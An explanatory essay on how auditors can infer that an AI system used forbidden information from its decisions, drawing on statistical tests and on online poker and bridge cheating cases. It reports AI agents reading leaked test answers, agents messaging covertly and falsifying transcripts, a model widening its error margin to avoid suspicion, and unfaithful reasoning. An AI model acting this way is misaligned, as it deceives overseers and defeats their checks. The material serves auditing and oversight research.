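# Inferring an AI system's hidden information access from its decisions

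## When does a decision reveal that a system knew something it should not?

An auditor sometimes needs to find out whether an AI system had a fact it should not have had when it made a decision. A log showing that the system opened a forbidden file would settle the question, but often the auditor has only the decision and a list of what the system was permitted to know. If the decision looks poor given that list but excellent given one extra fact, the system may have had that fact. Bridge committees have long reasoned this way about players whose bids were better than their own cards justified, and market regulators about traders who bought just before news broke.

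In a hypothetical case, a grain merchant asks an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as file search) how many tonnes of wheat a warehouse holds. The agent gets a folder with three unreliable sources: a handwritten ledger that gives 1,150 tonnes, a bundle of truck receipts that adds up to 1,210, and a drone survey that estimates 1,250. The agent answers 1,340. That figure matches yesterday's certified weighing, which is in the same folder, in a file that the agent's instructions forbid it to open.

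### Two references and a rule

*Visible information* is everything the system had permission to know when it decided, as far as the auditor can tell. Here that means the three documents, plus whatever the agent knows in general about ledgers, trucks and wheat. If a foreman had mentioned a late delivery to the agent and nobody told the auditor, an honest answer would look as if it relied on information the agent should not have had. *Hidden information* is a fact relevant to the decision that the system should not have had, which in this case is the certified weight. *Hidden access* is the system's possession of such a fact, by whatever route. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and an agent that finds the number by accident has hidden access just as much as one that went looking for it.

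The auditor then needs two references for comparison. The *honest reference* is the decisions the same system would make on the visible information alone, or an estimate of them. The *informed reference* is the decisions it would make if it also had the hidden information. In the warehouse case, the auditor can obtain both by rerunning the agent. Suppose that 100 runs in a folder without the file produce 98 answers between 1,150 and 1,250, and two near 1,340 because the agent counted some receipts twice. Suppose also that runs in which the merchant openly supplies the weighing produce answers between 1,330 and 1,350.

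A decision *a* is suspicious when it is in I, the set of sensible decisions for a system with the hidden information, but not in H, the set of sensible decisions for an honest system without it. Yan (2010) proposed this rule in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* to catch partners who secretly tell each other their cards. Each set must include every sensible decision, not only the best one, because several may be equally good and an honest player may pick any of them.

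Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations.

| Weight in the file | Agent's answer | Sensible if honest? | Sensible if informed? | What the auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 | 1,340 | No | Yes | Suspicious |
| 1,340 | 1,200 | Yes | No | No sign that the agent used the file |
| 1,207 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes | Nothing either way |
| 1,340 | 1,600 | No | No | Probably a blunder; no sign of this particular fact |

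A search for strange behaviour would flag the answer of 1,600 first, since it is the oddest of the four. The two-set rule does not flag it, because under that rule the auditor has to name a specific fact and show that the decision fits it. The auditor must name the fact carefully, as an agent may have seen only part of it. For example, an agent that had seen only the first two digits of the weighing might answer 1,320, which lies outside both sets as the auditor drew them. Yan makes a similar point about bridge, where cheats can tell each other about only the cards that matter instead of their whole hands.

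When the file holds 1,207 and the agent answers 1,200, the documents and the file support nearly the same answer. An agent would say something like 1,200 whether or not it had read the file, so an auditor can't tell from the answer whether it had. This is the most common situation in practice. A system can therefore have hidden access for months, and its decisions will look like honest competence as long as the visible information points to the right answer. Only cases where the documents and the file support different answers provide evidence, so an auditor with ten thousand decisions may have a few dozen worth examining.

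The verdict "nothing either way" is slightly too strong for numerical answers. If the agent had said exactly 1,207 tonnes, the answer would still be inside the honest range, but an honest agent would rarely give that exact figure. The set rule ignores this evidence because it treats all answers inside the range alike. Under the fuller definition, which uses probabilities, a *suspicious decision* is one that is unlikely under the honest reference and likely under the informed reference. The set rule is a rough version that is good enough when the options are few and distinct.

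Even a clear hit is weak evidence by itself. Two of the hundred honest reruns landed near 1,340 because of double counting, and the rule would have flagged both. Its *false alarm rate*, the probability that it flags a system with no hidden access, is therefore about 2%. The rule would flag about two hundred of ten thousand honest estimates. Yan called it "imprudent" to label a player a cheat after one or two suspicious plays, since a lucky gamble, a slip of the mouse or a brilliant move can produce the same record. Yan still thought a modest detector was worth having as a *screen*, a test that ranks cases for investigation without deciding guilt.

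### How the fact gets in

In AI systems hidden information arrives by three routes, and each leaves different traces.

*Leaked context* is hidden information that reaches a system while it works, for instance through its prompt, files, memory or tools. The warehouse agent received leaked context when it opened the weighing file. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions by searching the web, records a real case. An agent working on a test question about a specialty food shop came across a research paper that printed the test's answer, labelled as the ground truth. The agent then asked its page-reading tool to fetch the ground truth answer from that paper.

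*Contamination* means that test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test, most often through its training data. Suppose the warehouse's owner had published the certified weight online, and the developer had later included that page in the model's training data. The agent could then produce 1,340 from memory without opening the file. The same thing can happen on a large scale with benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, because many of them are public. Contamination overlaps with leaked context (the food-shop answer reached the agent during a test, so it counts as both), but it is useful to distinguish memory from live access because locking the folder prevents only live access. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that compete on machine-learning tasks. It defines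 leakage as access, during solving, to something that a genuinely new task would not offer, such as the task's own winning solutions, and treats contamination of the underlying model's training data as a separate problem.

A *covert channel* is a route by which systems pass information that the auditor does not see or cannot read. In the warehouse, a second agent with permission to open the weighing file might pass the figure to the estimator through an unmonitored shared space. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes an actual case in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

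The two-set rule does not depend on how the system got the information. An answer of 1,340 looks the same whether it came from the file, from training or from a colleague. The auditor can therefore notice a leak without having guessed where it was, but still has to find it afterwards.

### Having, using and being clever

Decisions can only reveal information that changed them. If an agent reads the weighing file but still answers 1,210, the figure from the truck receipts, its answer doesn't reveal its hidden access, whether it chose that figure to follow its instructions or to stay out of trouble. A suspicious answer is evidence that an agent used hidden information and therefore had it, while an unsuspicious answer is some evidence that the agent didn't use such information but very little evidence about whether it had any. An agent can also use hidden information and disguise the fact.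 The AI developer Anthropic reports in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview that an early version saw a forbidden answer by accident, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

Skill is harder to tell apart from access. Suppose a footnote on the truck receipts warns that the scale reads a tenth too low. A careless agent adds up the receipts and gets 1,210, while a careful one divides that total by 0.9 and gets about 1,344, which is inside the informed range even though the agent used only visible information. An auditor who had built the honest reference from careless agents would flag the careful one. Yan raised the same difficulty about bridge, where a beginner and a master can play the same hand quite differently and both be honest. This is why the honest reference is defined by the decisions *the same system* would make without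 hidden access. A weaker system, or the auditor's own idea of a reasonable answer, only approximates those decisions, and the approximation gets worse as systems become more capable than the people who check them.

In principle, an auditor can tell the two agents apart by changing the figure in the forbidden file to 900 tonnes and running the task again. The careful agent still answers 1,344, because its answer came from the receipts and the footnote. The agent that relies on the file now answers 900, which even the most skilled agent could not have derived from the documents. Such a number is a *planted secret*, a false or random fact that the auditor places where only a system with hidden access would find it. An auditor who has only one past decision to examine, and can no longer change the file, has to argue about what a skilled agent could have worked out, which can be disputed at length.

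### Why look at decisions at all

Inferring hidden access from a system's decisions is indirect. Checking what the system read, what its developer trained it on, or what reasons it gives would be simpler. Those checks are worth making, but each has failed in ways that matter here.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that test runs can take between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments) per task, far more than people can read. They built AI scanners to search transcripts for several flaws, including "ground truth access", their term for any unintended information that lets a model pass without doing the task. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. However, they also missed some cases, and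 their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks. Scanners can also only find what the log contains, and logs can be incomplete or altered. METR found that a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the records it received, and that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The task log is close to useless for detecting contamination, because the model took in the answer during training, months earlier. The auditor would need the training data, which developers rarely share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their main models. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

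A system's own account of its decision may not reveal hidden access. Many models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this text often doesn't show where the answer came from. In one set of experiments, researchers put an answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify its choice. Models usually adopted the supplied answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. This kind of error is especially harmful to an auditor looking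 for hidden access, because the false explanation is the one an honest solver would have given.

These models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a critique arguing that hint tests can overstate the problem, but newer evidence still shows it. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, produced a model whose loan decisions always followed a hidden rule while its written reasoning argued from the applicant's finances. Training can also accidentally make written reasoning less revealing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's account of a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Written reasoning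 still has some value as evidence. The Claude model that widened its margin of error wrote explicitly that it wanted the interval to look plausible.

In the hint experiments, researchers could tell that the hint mattered without the model reporting that it used the hint, because models often chose a different answer when the hint was absent. Asking the same question with and without the extra fact directly produces the informed reference and the honest reference, and the difference between them is evidence that the fact affected the decision. An auditor who arrives after the event usually has only one decision to examine and must estimate what the system would have done with different information.

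## What statistical test would show hidden access?

One suspicious answer from the warehouse agent proved little. A statistical test pools many decisions and limits the chance of wrongly flagging an honest system. To build one, the auditor needs a property that every honest system has and an informed system lacks.

### The property that hidden access breaks

Let V stand for the visible information, H for the hidden information and A for the action the system takes. (In Yan's rule for bridge the letter H meant something else, the set of sensible honest decisions.) An honest system works out its action from V, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Once the auditor knows V, learning H therefore doesn't help to predict A:

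P(A given V, H) = P(A given V)

Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. A and H can still be related across all cases, because a fuller warehouse produces both larger ledger figures, which raise an honest agent's estimate, and a heavier certified weighing. The relation disappears among cases with the same documents. If a hundred warehouses had identical paperwork but slightly different true weights, an honest agent's answers would be no higher for the heavier ones, while an agent that had read the weighing would give higher answers for them.

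In principle, this deals with the problem of skill. The careful agent that noticed the footnote about the scale got very close to the weighed figure, but only as close as the documents allowed. The true weight still differs from 1,344 tonnes by an amount that nobody could work out from the folder, and over many warehouses the careful agent's answers don't vary with that difference. Skill means using V better, and no use of V can violate the equation. If V fully determines H, there is no such difference, and no test can separate a skilled system from an informed one. The equation also holds for a system that has H and ignores it.

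A system that uses the hidden fact clumsily still breaks conditional independence, so the auditor doesn't have to prove that any decision was the best one given H. But working out which decisions would have been best still helps. A could depend on H in many ways, and a test that looks for all of them at once is less likely to detect any one of them. A system usually uses a fact to gain something, so the auditor can look for actions that shift towards whatever H makes advantageous. This raises the test's *power*, the probability that it flags a system that has hidden access and uses it.

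### What one decision is worth

Suppose the grain merchant has another agent, which sends a truck out at dawn either by the main road or by a detour. The roads office tosses a fair coin each night to decide whether to inspect the bridge on the main road the next day, and announces the result at noon. H is the result of the toss, with H = 1 meaning an inspection. An honest agent takes the detour on 20% of days, whatever the coin shows. An agent that can see the office's calendar takes the detour on 90% of inspection days and 5% of other days.

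For each day, the auditor divides the probability of the agent's choice under the informed reference by its probability under the honest reference. The result is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which that day's choice multiplies the odds of hidden access.

| Coin | Agent's choice | Probability if honest | Probability if informed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 (inspection) | Detour | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
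| H = 1 (inspection) | Main road | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| H = 0 (no inspection) | Detour | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| H = 0 (no inspection) | Main road | 80% | 95% | 1.19 |

A detour on an inspection day turns odds of hidden access of 1 to 1,000 into 4.5 to 1,000, while taking the main road on an inspection day divides the odds by eight. The starting odds depend on how common hidden access is, which the auditor can't learn from the test.

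Alan Turing did this kind of calculation as a codebreaker in 1940 and 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how he used the logarithms of the ratios, so that evidence could be added instead of multiplied, and calculated the expected evidence in advance to judge whether a procedure was worth running. An auditor can do the same for the truck. On an inspection day, the informed agent adds ln 4.5 = 1.50 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 2.08 with probability 0.1, which averages 1.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). On a day without an inspection, the average is 0.09. Inspections happen on half the days, so the expected evidence is about 0.62 nats per decision. Moving the odds from 1:1000 to 1000:1 means multiplying them by a million, which is 13.8 nats, or about 22 decisions at that rate. An honest agent's decisions lower the total by about 0.75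 nats a day on average, so three weeks would normally clear it.

The figure of 22 days is an average, and results vary considerably with luck. Good recalls that the spread of the evidence was "disconcertingly large" in Turing's work. In the truck example, the total after 22 days has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, so an informed agent whose record falls one standard deviation below the average would finish at odds of roughly 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. The auditor can save time by choosing inspection days, which provide about twelve times as much evidence as other days because an informed agent and an honest one would usually choose differently on them. About 12 inspection days would provide as much evidence, on average, as the original 22 days.

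Of the 0.62 nats a day, 0.19 comes from how often the informed agent takes the detour, which is on 47.5% of all days, against 20% for an honest agent. The auditor could detect this difference without looking at the coin, but it is the less reliable part of the evidence, because an honest agent that likes detours more than the auditor assumed would show it too. The other 0.43 nats comes from the agent matching its detours to the coin.

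Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each one correctly accounts for what happened on earlier days. If an honest agent takes the detour every day for a week because its map is outdated, those seven detours are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

Auditors seldom fix the number of decisions in advance. They watch until they have seen enough, which produces false alarms with an ordinary significance test. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because, as Turing also noticed, the average ratio for an honest agent is exactly one. On an inspection day, for instance, 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1. The auditor is in effect placing fair bets against the agent's honesty. If the agent is honest, the chance that a stake of one pound ever grows to a thousand is at most one in a thousand, whenever the auditor decides to stop. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing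 by Betting* (2022) applies this approach to conditional independence and traces sequential testing back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

The bets stay fair, and honest agents keep the same protection, even if the auditor is wrong about how an informed agent behaves. Suppose the auditor expects an informed agent to take the detour on 50% of inspection days and 15% of others, while the real one still has rates of 90% and 5%. Evidence then accumulates at 0.41 nats a day, and the auditor needs about 34 decisions instead of 22. A mistake about the honest reference is more serious, because the average ratio for an honest agent may then exceed one.

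### Redrawing the hidden fact

An auditor who knows that the coin is fair can test for hidden access without knowing how often an honest agent takes the detour. *Panning for Gold* (Candès et al., 2016) describes this method, called the *conditional randomization test*, with genetics as a main application.

The auditor first chooses a score that measures how closely the decisions follow H. Then, keeping V and the agent's actual decisions as they are, the auditor draws a new H for every case from its known distribution given V, computes the score again, and repeats this M times. The p-value, which is small when the real H fits the decisions unusually well, is

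p = (1 + number of redraws that score at least as high as the real H) / (1 + M)

If the agent had no access, the real coin tosses are one more draw from the same distribution as the others, and their score is no more likely to be the highest than any other. An honest agent therefore gets a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time. *Panning for Gold* proves that this holds for any score. It also holds for any honest system, however skilled or unusual, because the calculation doesn't use the honest reference.

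Say the truck agent took the detour on 9 days out of 20, and 8 of those 9 were inspection days. On the 11 days it took the main road, there was one inspection. One possible score counts the detours that fall on inspection days. Nine fair coins give eight or more inspections about 2% of the time, so p is about 0.02. Another score counts every day on which the choice matches the coin, including main-road days without an inspection. That score is 18 out of 20, and redrawn coins give 18 or more only about 0.02% of the time. Both scores are valid, but the second uses more of the evidence, because an informed agent would also take the main road when there is no inspection.

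Katsevich and Ramdas (2020) proved in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* that the best score is the probability of the observed decisions under the informed reference. No valid test has more power against the kind of informed system that reference describes. For the truck agent, this score is close to a count of agreements. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) points out that an error in the auditor's estimate of the informed reference reduces the test's power but doesn't make it flag honest systems more often. The auditor must choose a score before looking at H, because trying both scores on the real coins and reporting the better one would void this guarantee. Keeping only the inspection days would also void it, since this test would have nothing to redraw, although doing so is harmless for the likelihood ratio.

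### Why poker needs care

The redraws must come from the distribution of H given V, which is easy to get wrong in poker. Suppose an opponent holds a strong hand in 20% of deals, and raises with 90% of strong hands and 15% of weak ones. An honest player, who can't see the opponent's cards, folds to 70% of raises and 10% of the time otherwise. This player therefore folds against 64% of strong hands but only 19% of weak ones, which looks much like the play of someone who can see the cards.

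An auditor who redraws the opponent's cards from the rest of the deck, with a 20% chance of a strong hand whatever the betting, would in time flag almost every competent player. The raise was visible, so it belongs to V. The chance of a strong hand is 60% after a raise and about 3% without one. Once the redraws use those figures, the player no longer appears to know the hidden cards, since a player facing a raise folds 70% of the time against strong and weak hands alike. The 60% depends on how this opponent bets, so the auditor can't derive it from the rules of dealing. V must also exclude anything that happens after the decision, because the opponent's next action depends on both the cards and the player's action, and including it would make honest players look informed.

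Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in general terms in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. A common way to test whether two things are related is to shuffle one of them and see whether the match gets worse. If both depend on V, shuffling also breaks the relation that V creates, so the match can get worse even without hidden access. The usual fix is to shuffle only among cases with the same V, but when V has many parts, almost every case is unique. Grouping cases with similar V doesn't fully solve this, since an action based only on V can still correlate with H within a group. Berrett and colleagues instead reorder the observed values of H, favouring orders that are plausible given V. They also prove that if the auditor's distribution for H given V is slightly wrong, the false alarm rate rises only slightly.

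### No test works without assumptions

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when V is continuous, like a temperature with unlimited decimals, there is no useful general test that needs only a record of V, H and A and no knowledge of how they arose. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible honest system, then its chance of flagging any informed system is also at most 5%, no matter how blatant the system is or how long the record. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and flagging one system in twenty at random.

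*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with an example. Suppose that both the system's action and the hidden fact depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a visible number. The action and the fact are then correlated, but the visible number seems to have nothing to do with the correlation to anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit. The system appears to know the hidden fact, even though everything it used was in V.

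Shah and Peters construct such a case for any informed system. They round the hidden fact H to a limited number of digits and write those digits at the far end of V, where they barely change its value. This creates an honest twin, a system that does nothing wrong by acting on H because its visible information contains it. The twin's record is almost identical to the informed system's, so a test that flags the informed system more than 5% of the time must also flag the honest twin more than 5% of the time.

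Most tests in everyday use have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters required. The guarantee is only that, for each honest system, the false alarm rate will eventually settle at 5% or below as data accumulate. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, showed that weakening the requirement in this way helps only a little. A test can then do better than chance against every informed system in the long run, but any such test will flag some informed systems barely more than 5% of the time, no matter how long the record.

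An AI agent's visible information, V, is mostly text, which is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Shah and Peters note that when V takes only a few values, the auditor can test separately within each. But an agent may read hundreds of pages before it acts, and no two cases will match. The practical danger is also the same as in the theorem, because a decision can depend on a small visible detail that the auditor overlooks. The footnote about the scale was such a detail, comparable to a number's thirtieth decimal, although anybody could have read it.

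### Knowing how H arose, or modelling the honest reference

The auditor therefore needs some outside knowledge. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists assumptions that make testing possible, including a known or well-estimated distribution for one of the variables given V, and smoothness, meaning that cases with nearly the same V behave in nearly the same way. For hidden access, this leaves two main approaches. The auditor can use knowledge of how H was generated, as with the coin, and this knowledge is most secure when the auditor randomizes H personally. Otherwise, the auditor has to model the honest reference.

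In Shah and Peters's method, the auditor predicts H from V and A from V, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If the action is higher than predicted in the same cases where the hidden fact is higher than predicted, the system may have known the fact. The models' inaccuracies are multiplied together in the result, so neither model has to be very accurate as long as both improve fast enough with more data. The method misses access that pushes the action up in some situations and down in others, because those effects cancel. A study by He and colleagues covers a broader family of tests based on the same two predictions. It finds that the frequent false alarms in practice usually come from inaccurate predictions, not from information hidden in the thirtieth decimal place.

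Economists have worked on this problem for decades in car insurance, testing whether drivers know something about their own risk that insurers don't. If they do, those who choose fuller cover should have more accidents than others with the same recorded characteristics. *Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks* (Maliar and Salanié, 2022) examines 6,330 newly licensed French drivers. Of those with comprehensive cover, 5.7% filed a claim for an accident that was their fault, compared with 7.5% of those with the legal minimum. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if drivers had private knowledge, but it is weak evidence because the comparison mixes people who differ in age, region and car. The sample is too small to compare only drivers who match exactly, because the nine characteristics that insurers consider most important define more than 2.5 million types of driver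 and car. Maliar and Salanié therefore train a neural network to predict cover and claims from those characteristics.

A poor model of V can make the test find private information where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2004), in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance*, report that a 1994 study of an American insurer found signs of private information. Later work with similar Canadian data found none after allowing for non-linear pricing, and suggested that the first result came from an incomplete model. In French data, Dionne and colleagues found that studies had missed a real link between cover and claims because they left the driving record out of V. Drivers with bad records have more accidents but buy less cover, since their premiums are higher, and this pattern had cancelled out the link.

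An auditor can often rerun an AI system on V alone, which is impossible with a driver. Because conditional independence is symmetric in A and H, the randomization test can also keep the hidden fact fixed and use the reruns to redraw the action. In the warehouse case, the agent's actual answer fell in the informed range, as did two of the hundred reruns, so p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 100), or about 3%. This works only if the reruns lack the hidden fact, and a model that memorized the certified weight in training would still have it.

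## How did card players catch opponents who could see hidden cards?

In August 2007 Todd Witteles, a professional poker player in Las Vegas, thought he had found an easy opponent on the website Absolute Poker. A newcomer called Greycat was making large bets with weak cards, a style that normally loses money fast. Witteles lost $15,000 to Greycat in a series of one-on-one games and at first blamed luck. HeraldNet's reprint of a Washington Post investigation, *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), reports that he later thought Greycat might have escaped notice by not taunting him in the chat box.

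Greycat could see Witteles's cards. In that case and a larger one at a sister site, UltimateBet, players inferred the hidden access from how the cheaters played before account records confirmed it.

In Texas hold 'em, the game Witteles was playing, each player gets two private cards, known as hole cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. Players bet before any shared cards appear, then again after the first three (the flop), after the fourth and after the fifth. A player can fold (give up the hand and any money already bet), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase it). Each player can see their own hole cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The opponents' hole cards are hidden information.

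### Play that fitted the hidden cards

Serge Ravitch, a lawyer turned professional player, went through thousands of old hands with software that stores and analyses games. In CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008), he says that one suspect bet everything when an opponent was bluffing and folded when the opponent had a strong hand.

An honest player can't tell a bluff from the same bet made with a strong hand. Good players estimate how often an opponent bluffs, but they still call some strong hands and fold to some bluffs. Suppose a suspect faces 30 final bets that look the same, ten of which are bluffs, and calls ten times. If the suspect can't see the cards, the chance of calling exactly the ten bluffs is one in 30 million. This is a very simple conditional randomization test, and the suspect's skill doesn't affect the result.

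The victims were well placed to make such a check, because the information hidden from the suspect was their own cards, which their software had saved. But they often lacked part of the information the suspect could legitimately see, because the site didn't reveal the suspect's cards after a fold. A fold against a pair of kings could mean that the suspect had seen the kings, or only that the suspect held a weak hand, such as a seven and a two.

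Players also posted the most outrageous hands on forums. According to Freakonomics' *The Absolute Poker Cheating Scandal Blown Wide Open*, these examples convinced virtually all serious players that someone had cheated. But hand-picked examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who plays thousands of hands will make a few calls that look impossible. People can also argue for years over one strange decision, such as the jack-four call of 2022.

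### How unlikely were the winnings?

Win rates avoid cherry-picking because they include every recorded hand. At UltimateBet, suspicion centred on an account called NioNio. Goodin (2008) reports in *Net sleuths spot poker site cheat code* that the account won $300,000 in 3,000 hands and finished ahead in 13 of the 14 sessions that a tracking website had recorded.

The size of NioNio's winnings was much harder to explain than the record of winning sessions. A strong honest player who wins 60% of sessions would win at least 13 out of 14 about once in 120 tries, so a large site should have several players with such a record. Michael Josem, a computer security expert and poker player, compared NioNio's win rate with those of 870 other accounts that had at least 2,500 recorded hands. It was ten standard deviations above the average, according to Richard Marcus's blog (2008). Josem calculated about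 15 standard deviations for the main suspect at Absolute Poker.

Players had singled out NioNio because of its winnings, and the most extreme of many records always looks unlikely on its own. Card Player gives the example of a player who reports an impressive win rate online. To judge that record, a reader would need to know how many similar players didn't post. Correcting for this selection effect changes little in NioNio's case. If win rates follow a bell curve, the luckiest of 870 honest accounts would usually be about three standard deviations above the average, and the luckiest of a million about five.

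The lottery comparisons published with these figures deserve less trust. Josem equated 10 standard deviations with winning a one-in-a-million lottery four days in a row, and 15 with winning six times in a row. On a bell curve, 15 would correspond to more than eight wins. But a few enormous pots can change a win rate a lot, and there are no honest accounts with results that extreme to check against, so nobody knows whether poker results follow a bell curve that far from the average. The safe conclusion is that NioNio's results were far outside anything seen among the comparison accounts.

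A high win rate can have other causes, such as a software fault or a partner who loses on purpose. The folds and all-in bets suggested that the opponents could see hidden cards, while the win rates made it implausible that the pattern came from a few lucky hands.

UltimateBet's managers told The Washington Post that the winning statistics "were certainly suspicious and should have been flagged for investigation". The previous owners had given the accounts VIP status, which exempted them from the usual scrutiny. In a statement reprinted in Card Player (2008), the site's owner, Tokwiro, says that concerns about NioNio triggered its review.

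### What the leaked file and the account records added

In September 2007 Marco Johnson paid $1,000 to enter a tournament at Absolute Poker and came second to an account called Potripper, which won all 20 hands of their final duel. Johnson asked the site for his hand history, but somebody there sent him a 65,000-line spreadsheet instead. The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating* reports that it contained every player's hole cards at every table and the email and internet addresses of the people watching.

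Potripper folded the first two hands. The players who studied the file noticed that another account began watching the table at the third hand and stayed for every hand Potripper played after that. Ordinary spectators can't see hole cards. After the observer arrived, Potripper didn't fold before the flop for about 20 minutes, then folded in a hand where another player held a pair of kings.

The file therefore gave investigators something auditors rarely have, decisions by the same player before and after the suspected access began. The first two hands are weak evidence on their own, since honest players often fold twice in a row. The run without a fold is more unusual, since a very loose player who enters 60% of pots would play 20 consecutive hands without folding only about once in 27,000 tries. The run is consistent with seeing the cards, because a player who knows when opponents are weak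 can bluff with any hand, but a reckless player might also refuse to fold.

The fold against the kings helps distinguish the two explanations. With eight opponents, at least one holds a pair of kings in about 4% of hands, so the coincidence would be fairly surprising if Potripper's fold had nothing to do with the other players' cards. However, whoever had the kings may have raised first, and an honest player could have folded in response.

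Using the addresses in the file, players traced the observer to the servers that hosted Absolute Poker and the suspected cheater to the modem of one of its employees, which they could not have done from the play alone. The company had previously stated that "a super-user account does not exist in our software". In October 2007 it admitted an internal breach and began sending refunds totaling $1.6 million. Hard-Boiled Poker's *Something Is Missing Here* (2008) suggests that without the misdirected file, players might never have proved any of this.

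The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, a regulator on Mohawk territory near Montreal, licensed Absolute Poker. Card Player's *KGC Fines Absolute Poker $500,000 for Security Breach* summarizes the commission's findings of January 2008. The cheating lasted about six weeks from 14 August 2007 and involved seven usernames. A flaw in how the software recorded hands had exposed the hole cards during play. The commission also found that the site had deleted some of its logs. Victims still had the hands they had saved on their own computers, which is one advantage of evidence from decisions.

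Even after the findings came out, accounts differed on who had been playing. The Washington Post described a single cheater who used several screen names, while Card Player described an insider who told associates what the hidden cards were. Either arrangement could have produced the same folds and raises.

Records were even more important at UltimateBet. Players had used win rates to find NioNio and seven other suspicious accounts. The commission, which could examine the site's own data, found 23 accounts that had used 117 usernames between June 2003 and December 2007. According to Gaming Intelligence, the cheaters logged in to an account called AuditMonster2 to reach illicit software on the site's servers, then played from other accounts while they saw opponents' hidden cards. UltimateBet refunded $22.05 million to players and paid a $1.5 million fine.

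Changing usernames made the cheats harder to catch, both by eye and statistically. If luck is the only source of noise, a cheat's distance from the average in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of hands. An edge that puts an account ten standard deviations above the average after 3,000 hands puts it only one above after 30, which is not unusual. Anyone who could link a hundred of these short records to the same person would recover the full signal, but opponents at the table couldn't do that.

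In September 2008 the Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) announced "clear and convincing evidence" that Russell Hamilton, a former world champion associated with UltimateBet, was the main person responsible for the cheating and had benefited from it. According to the final decision of 2009, quoted in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, most of the devices and internet addresses used by the cheating accounts were directly connected to Hamilton, and most of the accounts had moved money through his player accounts. None of this evidence came from the way he played. By June 2009, nobody had faced criminal charges in either case.

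### A bid that made sense only with both hands

Ravitch thought Potripper could have avoided suspicion by losing a few hands. A bridge partnership that occasionally exchanges a little information may never build up an extraordinary record, so investigators have to look more closely at individual decisions. Yan tried to automate this with his two-set rule, which he illustrated with a bid from a real online session.

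Bridge has two partnerships, North–South and East–West. Each player holds 13 of the 52 cards, and the players first bid in an auction. A bid names a trump suit and the number of tricks above six that the partnership must win, so 2♠ means eight tricks with spades as trumps. The final bid becomes the contract, which the partnership that made it then tries to fulfil.

In Yan's example, South passed, West bid 1♥, North doubled and East bid 2♥. By convention, North's double showed a good hand with few hearts and asked South to name his best suit. South held ♠Q52 ♥864 ♦AJT86 ♣54. His best suit was diamonds, which rank below hearts, so he would have had to bid 3♦ to name it. Yan's honest set contains only that bid. South bid 2♠ instead, with just three spades, and everyone passed.

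North had six spades, including the ace, king and jack. With nine spades between the two hands, 2♠ was an excellent contract. It is also the only bid in Yan's informed set, which makes it suspicious. It is more suspicious because doubling was a poor choice with North's hand, and South's bid corrected that mistake although he had no honest way of knowing about it.

Which bids an honest player might have made is open to argument. South didn't have to answer after East's bid, so a pass was also reasonable, and a player reluctant to promise nine tricks might have gambled on 2♠. Suppose one in 20 honest players would bid 2♠, compared with nine in ten who knew North's cards. The bid would then multiply the odds that South knew North's cards by 18. That justifies looking at the pair's other hands but is far from proof. Yan had warned against judging a player on one or two such plays, but expected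 luck to become a less plausible explanation as they accumulated.

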